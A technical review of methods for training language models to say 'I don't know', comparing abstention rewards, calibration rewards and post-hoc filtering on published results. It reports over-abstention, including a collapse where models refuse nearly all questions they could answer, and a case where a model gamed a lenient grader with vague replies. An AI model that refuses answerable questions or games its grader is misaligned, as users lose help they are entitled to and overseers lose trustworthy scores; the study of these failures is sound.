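The standard for counting a question as known works like a confidence threshold, except that the developer sets it before training. If one right answer in ten attempts is enough, a question the model gets right only 10% of the time still has a 65% chance of counting as known, which would be reckless for children's doses. If all ten must be right, a question the model gets right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of counting as unknown.

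Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 8,000 general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They measured over-abstention as a share of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

| | Abstains when it would otherwise be wrong | Over-abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that allows abstention, no training | 34% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
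| Absolute | 48% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Absolute, with confidence stated in words | 59% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 68% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The absolute version beat prompting on every measure. The multisample version caught the most errors but withheld almost one in six answers that the original model had got right. On clear questions from another dataset, Natural Questions, that share rose to 24%. Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have known about. The multisample version abstained on 86% of them and the absolute version on only 34%, so a model can learn to abstain on familiar kinds of question without recognising that a subject is new to it.

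GPT-4 rated the original model 8.62 out of 10 for helpfulness and the multisample version 8.56. But the requests were for tasks such as summaries and creative writing, which rarely call for abstention, so the ratings are weak evidence of how much helpfulness is lost for someone who wants a factual answer.

R-Tuning's results are harder to interpret. After training, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model declined 96% of questions with false premises, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the test contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%. A better test is whether the model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this with average precision, which averages the accuracy of the answers above each possible confidence cut-off. R-Tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average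 precision from 52% to 69% on exam questions, but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 78% to 75% on unfamiliar topics in another dataset.

Cheng and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model abstained on too many questions it could answer correctly. They reduced this over-abstention with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely. Their pairs ranked a right answer above an abstention for questions the model could answer, and an abstention above a wrong answer for questions it could not.

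### Why the labels go stale

The labels record which questions the model could answer before training, but training changes this. The model may forget some answers, or get better at recalling others or finding them in a document. For example, if it never gave the right exit fee for a fund before training but has since learned to read the fee from the fund's fact sheet, its target for that question is still "I don't know".

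Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) report two results in *TruthRL* that fit this explanation. They marked a question as unknown if a model got it wrong 256 times in a row. When they added these fixed labels to a method that otherwise scored the model's current answers, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, averaged over four tests, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. The drop is small, and the extra reward for abstaining on marked questions could also explain it.

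With a fixed set of preference pairs, DPO scored −10.1 on the same measure. When Wei and colleagues instead collected new pairs from the current model after each round of training, the score rose to 12.6 by the third round but fell to −2.0 in the fourth. The new pairs helped but did not make the training stable.

### A three-way reward

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels by scoring answers that the model has just written. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring behind Chow's rule with λ set to 1. If *p* is the probability that the model is right, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which breaks even with abstaining at 50%. The model should therefore answer when it is 80% likely to be right, which earns +0.6 on average, and abstain when it is 30% likely to be right, because answering would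 earn −0.4.

For each training question, the model writes a group of replies, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. The model never calculates *p*. If five of eight replies are wrong (−1 each) and three are abstentions (0 each), the average reward is −0.625, so abstentions become more likely. If the five answers had been right, the average would have been +0.625, and abstentions would have become less likely. A two-way reward gives −1 to anything but a right answer, so the five wrong answers and three abstentions would all score the same, and the model would learn nothing from them.

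Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions from CRAG, a test of factual knowledge, and gave it retrieved documents to read. The table shows its results on new questions from the same test.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers only | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 49% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
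| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave fewer wrong answers than the model trained with the two-way reward, avoiding more than five for each right answer it lost. Much of its gain over the untrained model came from learning to answer better, which the model trained with the two-way reward also did.

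Without retrieved documents, R-Tuning and TruthRL abstained at similar rates, averaging 47% and 49% of questions across four tests, which allows a fairer comparison. TruthRL got 31% of all questions right and R-Tuning 20%, so TruthRL was much better at choosing when to abstain. The difference was even larger on school mathematics, which neither method's training included. The model had solved 83% of these problems before training. After R-Tuning, it solved 2% and abstained on 91%, while after TruthRL it solved 85% and abstained on 3%.

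A break-even point of 50% is still far too low for a child's dose. One way to raise it is to give abstention a reward *r* of its own, which moves the break-even point to (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

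They prefer zero because it gives the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score also sets λ to 1. If λ is above about 1.7, the model trained with +0.5 is the best of the three.

A higher reward for abstaining makes the model more cautious but does little to help it tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 7.2 points of right answers and 2.5 points of wrong ones.

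*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from the same adjustment on medical entrance exam questions. Raising the abstention reward for Qwen-3-4B from −0.5 to 0.3 cut wrong answers from 39% to 10%, but also cut right answers from 61% to 48%. Selective risk therefore fell from 39% to 18%. The test had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by several points. The right setting also depends on the model, since a 2-billion-parameter model abstained on every question at 0.3.

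Reinforcement learning can only encourage abstentions that the model already produces. Before training, the smaller model abstained on about 0.03% of mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the rate was zero, because there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers said "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, this model abstained on 39% of problems, but it solved only 35%, compared with 66% for the version that never abstained.

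### Rewarding the model for naming what is missing

TruthRL teaches a model to abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Underspecified questions need a different response. If a parent asks about a medicine dose without giving the child's weight, for example, "I don't know" doesn't tell them that the weight is missing.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, reward a model for spotting unanswerable questions and saying what is missing. One of their examples gives an equation for *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on about 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. A small verifier model compared each explanation with a reference explanation.

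| Reply | Reward if the question is answerable | Reward if it is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a correct explanation of what is missing | −1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" without one | −1 | +0.3 |

Abstain-R1 gives an extra point to any reply in the required format. On an answerable question, it scores a wrong answer higher than an abstention, while TruthRL does the reverse. Abstain-R1 therefore encourages the model to guess when the question is complete but the model doesn't know the answer. For medical or financial advice, a developer would probably need to combine the two rewards.

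How sure should the model be that something is missing before it abstains? Suppose it would get half of answerable questions right, and its explanations of what is missing are correct 80% of the time. Abstaining then earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 on an unanswerable question and −1 on an answerable one. If the question has probability *q* of being unanswerable, abstaining is better when

$$0.86q - (1-q) > 0.5(1-q)$$

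which means that *q* must be above about 64%. Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the break-even point would be only 37%.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on about 2,900 questions, mostly from the same collections as the training data. In the table, "needless abstention" is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained. This overstates how often the model abstained needlessly, because it would have answered some of those questions incorrectly.

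| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Needless abstention | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Unanswerable questions correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 10.9% | 58.4% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

The small model overtook two much larger ones on unanswerable questions but remained far behind them on answerable ones. It improved less on material it had not trained on. On Abstain-QA, a separate test, it abstained on 40% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%, while its accuracy on answerable ones barely changed.

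When unanswerable questions were left out of the training, the model answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 57.2% under the full method, but it abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable questions instead of 68.1%. It abstained needlessly on 0.5% of answerable questions instead of 20.4%. On answerable questions, the full method reduced right answers by 10.3 percentage points and wrong answers by 9.6. Its abstentions there were only a little better chosen than random ones, so nearly all of the benefit came from abstaining on unanswerable questions.

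The penalty for needless abstention controls much of this balance:

| Reward for abstaining on an answerable question | Accuracy on answerable questions | Needless abstention | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Introducing a penalty made a large difference, as the calculation above suggested it would. Doubling the penalty did not make the model abstain less on unanswerable questions, so either the relationship is not simple or the two runs differed by chance.

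The model learned to explain what is missing mostly from the worked examples. When trained by reinforcement learning alone, it abstained on 65% of unanswerable questions but correctly explained what was missing in only 8.5% of them. With the worked examples but no reward for explanations, that figure was 50%. A financial chatbot would also need examples of good replies, such as one telling the 56-year-old that the answer depends on the type of retirement account.

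### Checking answers against documents

The rewards described so far need a reference answer for every training question. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, check replies against web pages instead. They collected up to ten relevant pages for each prompt. During training, a search program picks out the most relevant passages, and a larger model looks for contradictions between them and the reply. The reward is 1 if the larger model finds none and 0 otherwise.

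"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a right answer. With this reward alone, a model could get a perfect score by abstaining every time. A second term in the objective discourages this by penalising the model for drifting away from its original behaviour:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the original model}$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same replies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The way to gain reward with the smallest penalty is to make wrong replies rarer while keeping the ratio of right answers to abstentions the same. If the original model answered a question correctly 30% of the time, abstained 10% of the time and was wrong the other 60%, removing only the wrong replies would leave 75% right answers and 25% abstentions.

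Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on prompts from real chatbot conversations. They then tested it on PopQA, which asks for facts about often obscure subjects, and GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when it was unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% | 22% |
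| PopQA, after training | 18% | 27% | 55% | 40% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% | 61% |

After training, the model gave about 12% fewer right answers on PopQA and 9% fewer on GPQA, a small loss given how many fewer errors it made. Training had not removed the knowledge behind those answers. When the prompt required a best guess, the model was slightly more accurate on both tests than before training. But 60% of the answers it still gave on PopQA were wrong, an error rate no medical or financial service could accept.

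The same reward works for longer replies. In biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). The average score on ten tests of general ability, including mathematics and programming, was 61.6 before training and 62.2 after. Chen and colleagues stopped training if any of these scores dropped by more than 10%, which partly guaranteed this result.

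Checking replies against documents would be a natural way to set rewards in medicine and finance, where official guidelines and tax rules are easier to find than thousands of graded answers. But the checker rewards any reply it cannot contradict. If its search misses the leaflet for a particular syrup, a reply that gives the wrong dose receives the full reward.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

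Liang and colleagues ran all three approaches on their own test. For prompting, they gave the model five worked examples, one of them unanswerable. They also tried a longer version of fine-tuning that used DeepSeek-V3's worked solutions to the reinforcement learning questions.

| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Needless abstention | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Unanswerable questions correctly explained |
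|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| 3B model, fine-tuning | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| 3B model, longer fine-tuning | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| 3B model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| 32B model, five examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |

Five examples in the prompt raised the 3B model's abstention on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%, so the model could already do most of what training seemed to add. Reinforcement learning beat prompting on every measure, but longer fine-tuning lowered accuracy by ten points while producing more abstentions and better explanations. A developer who can afford the 32B model would do better to use it with a good prompt than to train the small one, since the 32B model matched Abstain-R1 on unanswerable questions and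 was far more accurate on answerable ones.

In other comparisons, the advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning looks less certain. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method, and TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning, on AbstentionBench, a large collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. On six representative datasets, TruthRL averaged 77.8 and R-Tuning 75.1 with Llama-3.1-8B. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the averages were 86.0 and 85.6. The training used only 656 questions, and each result comes from a single run, so the gap for Qwen3-8B could easily be due to chance.

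Pan and colleagues also propose refining the three-way reward by giving abstentions extra credit on questions the model mostly gets wrong and taking credit away on those it mostly gets right. This strengthens the incentive to abstain on the former and answer the latter, but leaves the break-even point at 50%. The refinement had a higher F1 score than TruthRL on only 17 of 31 datasets.

The wording of the prompt still matters after training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ordinary training in mathematics, with no reward for abstaining. When the prompt invited the model to abstain, it identified 60% of unanswerable questions before this training and 50% afterwards. Without the invitation, it identified 39% before and 45% afterwards. They also found that reinforcement learning with rewards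 for abstention helped mainly when the prompt invited the model to abstain. Before the mathematics training, their own method trains the model to judge which of two chains of reasoning is more trustworthy. Without an invitation to abstain, this method raised the F1 score by 5.6 points over ordinary training. A company that runs its own chatbot can put the invitation in every prompt, but a model that needs it may go back to guessing when someone else builds a product on it and omits the invitation.

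## When rewarded abstention goes wrong, and two alternatives

A three-way reward favors a model that abstains on the right questions, but training does not always produce one. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, the model should learn to answer whenever it is more than 82% likely to be right. Che and colleagues show that under some conditions it instead learns to abstain on nearly everything, including questions it would almost always get right.

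### How a model stops answering

Suppose a model gets half of its training questions right 90% of the time and the other half right only 20% of the time. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But a model that starts by answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to answer questions of both kinds less often.

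This can happen because the same parameters affect how readily the model answers every question. Training on an easy question makes the model more willing to answer, while training on a hard one makes it less willing, and here the effect of the hard question is more than seven times as strong. The model therefore becomes less willing to answer both kinds. It could recover by learning to tell easy questions from hard ones, but by then training has lost most of its effect.

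If *a* is the model's probability of answering and *p* its chance of being right, each training step changes its willingness to answer in proportion to

$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\bigr]$$

Here *v* is the log-odds of answering, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and *v*<sub>0</sub> is its value in the original model. The terms before β are the average reward for answering. The last term comes from the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which has strength β and pulls the model back towards the original. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both the average reward and the penalty term. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore learns almost nothing from the questions it could get right, and the pull towards the original model weakens too.

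The penalty is also too small to stop the model from moving towards always abstaining. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, abstaining on all of them incurs a penalty of about 2.1β per question, or 0.02 points when β is 0.01. The model saves more than a full point by no longer answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress on a training graph even though a model that never answers also earns zero.

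Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard general knowledge questions. They made the model begin each reply with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could measure its exact probability of answering. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

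The model had stopped answering easy questions because of what it learned from hard ones. In a control run with no reward signal on the hard questions and everything else the same, the median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000.

### When collapse happens

According to the theory, collapse requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose reward on average, the model must choose during training whether to abstain, and it must make that choice using a limited internal signal shared by all questions. If the model could adjust its willingness to answer separately for each question, it would end up close to following Chow's rule.

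Many models would meet the requirement that answering loses reward, at least on hard questions. When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so nearly all the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. Che and colleagues argue that training such a model on those questions with the same penalty would initially push it towards abstaining, if it already abstains when its confidence is below a fairly sharp threshold.

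A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed within ten steps. Its probability of answering easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median returned to 1.0 but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions it could answer. This was a single run, and many developers would have stopped training long before the recovery.

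TruthRL, the three-way reward method from the previous section, cut errors without collapsing. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty for a wrong answer is only 1, so a model that answers everything loses reward only if it is right less than half the time. Training with retrieved documents may keep a model above that level. Before Wei and colleagues trained it, their Llama model was right on about 53% of the questions it answered, which fits this explanation.

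It does not fit every case, however. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues used TruthRL to train Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA. Their figures imply that the original model would have got about 80% of the test questions wrong, so answering everything would have lost reward. Yet the trained model answered 20% of the questions and got 71% of those right. This may be because TruthRL models write "I don't know" in ordinary text, while Che and colleagues forced the model to choose in its first token whether to answer. Che and colleagues have not tested free-text refusals, so it is unclear how often ordinary training would lead to a full collapse.

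### How normalising rewards changes the penalty

GRPO, the training method behind TruthRL, can distort the penalty in another way. After subtracting the group's average from each reply's reward, it usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This normalisation keeps updates similar in size across questions, but it can erase the difference between a small penalty and a large one.

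Suppose that seven of eight replies abstain and the eighth is a wrong answer with a reward of −4.5. The average is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer ends up with a normalised score of −2.65. If the eighth reply had been right, with a reward of +1, its score would have been +2.65. The wrong answer now counts for no more than the right one, as if the penalty were 1. In a group of *G* replies with a single answer, the score is always

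$$\pm\sqrt{G-1}$$

whatever penalty the developer chose. Training then encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A question the model gets right 70% of the time falls above this new threshold, although answering it would lose 0.65 points on average under the intended reward.

This happens when answers are so rare that most groups contain at most one. When answers are more common, the intended threshold of 82% still determines whether training encourages or discourages answering. For questions with a 50% to 82% chance of a right answer, the two effects balance when the model answers about once per group, so how often it answers these questions depends on a technical setting, the number of replies in a group.

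Che and colleagues confirmed the calculation by training a small decision layer on top of a frozen model. Once answers were rare enough, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 did not change the direction or size of the average update. The collapses described above occurred without this normalisation, so avoiding it would not prevent them. But a developer who raises the penalty to make a medical model more careful could run into both problems.

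### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with TruthRL's own rewards. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, where it had been right on only 41% of the questions it answered. With 64 questions in each training batch, the model soon abstained on everything. Every reply in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from. With batches of 128 or 256, its accuracy still dropped sharply early in training.

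They call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to the mix of replies in each group. Most of the groups that affected how often the model abstained contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always scores above average, so training makes the model abstain more often before it has had a chance to find right answers.

Normalisation also removes the effect of the abstention reward's size in these groups. Because each group has only two reward values, an abstention gets the same normalised score whether its reward is −0.9 or +0.5. This probably helps explain why Zhang and colleagues could barely control how often TruthRL answered. The table shows coverage for three of their nine combinations of model and dataset.

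| Reward for abstaining | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 73.9% | 50.1% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 72.7% | 50.5% | 43.4% |
| +0.5 | 72.7% | 46.4% | 45.5% |

In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the model answered more questions as the reward for abstaining rose. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything when abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer (−1). Coverage fell abruptly when the score for abstaining was raised to −0.9, then changed little or erratically with further increases. A higher reward did make the model abstain more in Wei and colleagues' own experiment, but a developer cannot count on getting a particular coverage by adjusting the reward.

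To fix this, KARL makes the reward depend on whether the model seems able to answer the question. The model writes eight replies to each question.

| Reply | At least one of the eight replies is right | None is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 |
| Abstention | −1 | +1 |

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the reward in the table, and the other half give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under the 1-or-0 reward, a group with no right answers has no effect, so it can't push the model towards abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use the reward in the table, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

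The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that the model did not train on.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 59% |
| Natural Questions, TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 25% |
| Natural Questions, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 28% |
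| BioASQ, before training | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% | 44% |
| BioASQ, TruthRL | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% | 9% |
| BioASQ, KARL | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% | 14% |

KARL avoided TruthRL's loss of right answers and scored higher on the paper's combined measure of reliability, but it also gave more wrong answers. On BioASQ, it gave 3.4 more right answers than TruthRL for each extra wrong one, so it is the better model only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 3.4. A 90% threshold implies a penalty of 9, at which TruthRL would score higher.

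The extra errors are unsurprising, because KARL's reward favours answering even when the model is quite unsure. If the other seven replies are all answers, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when

$$(1-p)^7 > p$$

which means when *p* is below about 20%. A chatbot that recommends children's doses would need a much higher threshold.

KARL also depends heavily on the training questions. When Gao and colleagues used only questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the trained model abstained on 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong. Almost every training group would have contained a right answer, so the model was hardly ever rewarded for abstaining.

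When a language model graded each reply as right, wrong or an abstention, the model being trained also learned to exploit the grader with vague replies, which could pass as right if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. Gao and colleagues stopped this by using fixed phrases such as "I don't know" to detect abstentions. A medical model trained with a lenient grader could similarly learn to hide a guess among disclaimers.

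Zeng, Huang and colleagues propose another fix in *UCPO* (2026). It normalises the rewards for definite answers separately from those for expressing uncertainty, and adjusts the reward for uncertainty as the model improves and to suit the question's difficulty. They report better reliability in mathematics and general tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, coverage was erratic. Qwen2.5-7B trained with UCPO answered only 15% of Natural Questions, compared with 51% under TruthRL, but it answered 37% of the harder PopQA, and 61% of those answers were wrong.

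### Always answering and reporting confidence

Che and colleagues' own solution is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold for abstaining only when people use the system. Collapse is impossible because the model never has the option to abstain during training. The same model can also use different thresholds for different questions, such as 70% for definitions of financial terms and 99% for children's doses.

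The reward has to encourage accurate confidence without encouraging wrong answers. The Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, does only the first. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and reports 30% confidence, its average Brier penalty is 0.21. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports 0% confidence, its penalty is zero. A model trained on the Brier score alone can therefore lower its penalty by giving wrong answers to hard questions and reporting 0% confidence.

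Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for a right answer. Their method is called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), and its reward is

$$y - (c-y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

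For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals *p*. It is then *p*², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The table compares average rewards for a model that reports its confidence accurately.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | RLCR | Two points for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
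| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

The last column shows the variant that Che and colleagues used. They recommend giving more than one point for a right answer because RLCR's reward barely rises with accuracy when the model is nearly always wrong. Raising the model's chance of being right from 0% to 1% adds 0.0001 points under RLCR, but 0.0101 when a right answer earns two points.

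Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score, for example, penalizes confident errors without limit. If a right answer also earns one point, a model that accurately reports a 50% chance of being right averages −0.19, which is worse than the zero it would get for a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of these paragraphs so the model would often lack information it needed. The table compares their model with one trained the ordinary way, which rewards only right answers. It shows results on HotpotQA and the average across six other datasets.

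| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model's confidence much better calibrated while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

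The confidence score is still a weak filter. Its AUROC of 0.69 is slightly below the 0.71 in Yona and colleagues' simulation, where meeting a strict error limit required discarding half of the right answers. On mathematics problems, RLCR was no better calibrated than a separate confidence model, and its scores separated right from wrong answers less well (AUROC 0.67 versus 0.78).

On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's confidence scores still ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well as before (AUROC barely changed), but stated confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points. A developer could not safely apply Chow's rule directly to these scores, but a threshold tuned on labelled questions from the new subject might still work. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them also often added up to more than 100%.

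Later work continues to modify this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

Che and colleagues tested their version on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had caused the collapse. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its coverage of questions it could answer rose from 47% to about 80%. In the single 7B run, coverage ended at 98%. A small added layer estimated confidence from the model's activations after the model had read the question, so they did not test confidence stated in words. The results may not carry over to stated confidence, which Kumaran found partly reflects commitment to an answer, although RLCR shows that rewards can improve it.

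Training has to score confidence across the whole range, even if the product withholds every answer below a single threshold. In simulations, Che and colleagues gave every confidence below the threshold the same score. The model started out overconfident, and its confidence on questions it should not answer fell only as far as the threshold, because lowering it further did not raise the score.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

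A simpler option is to train the model only to answer well and use a separate tool to score confidence. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). They reward right answers and penalise everything else during training. They then score confidence in each answer with a method such as semantic entropy or a probe, and withhold answers that score below a threshold.

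The error rates of TAPS and a model trained to abstain are compared at the same coverage. If a TruthRL model answers 72.7% of questions, the TAPS threshold is set so that TAPS also answers 72.7%.

They also separate two reasons why a trained model may make fewer errors at the same coverage. It may have become better at answering, or it may be better at distinguishing answers to withhold from answers to give. If the original model's error rate is *r*<sub>0</sub> and coverage is *c*, selective risk is

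$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

*G*<sub>ans</sub> measures answering ability. It is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*<sub>dis</sub> measures distinguishing ability. It is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong.

For example, in Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the original model would get about 398 of every 1,000 questions wrong, and both systems abstain on 273.

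| Per 1,000 questions | Original model with semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without abstention or training | 398 | 398 |
| Errors avoided by abstaining | 237 | 235 |
| Net errors corrected by training | 0 | 45 |
| Remaining errors | 161 | 118 |
| Selective risk | 22% | 16% |

TruthRL was no better at choosing when to abstain. Its whole advantage came from 45 extra corrections. The same pattern held on average across three models and three datasets, where 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions fell on questions the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. Weaker confidence scores had lower percentages, at 74.8% for P(True) and 59.5% for log-probability. Comparing TruthRL only with log-probability would therefore make it look much better at choosing when to abstain than it is.

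TAPS aims to produce the same corrections through ordinary accuracy training. The table gives average selective risk, using a probe's output as the confidence score. Coverage differs between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method trained to abstain | Its selective risk | Original model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
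| TruthRL, average of three reward settings | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS beat R-Tuning by 8.1 percentage points and UCPO by 9.4. Even the original model with a probe beat both. TAPS beat TruthRL by only 1.5 points, winning 17 of 27 comparisons. It won all nine with Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, but just eight of 18 with the other two models, where its average risk was slightly higher than TruthRL's. These results show that TAPS is competitive with TruthRL, and perhaps better for reasoning models, but not that it is generally more accurate.

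The clearer advantage of TAPS is that a developer can change how often it answers by moving the threshold, with no further training. A developer can also add a probe to a TruthRL model, but this can only make the model abstain more, because there is no answer to recover when it has written "I don't know". At low coverage, TruthRL with a probe sometimes had a lower error rate than TAPS on two of the three datasets. That may matter in medicine, where a strict threshold would keep coverage low.

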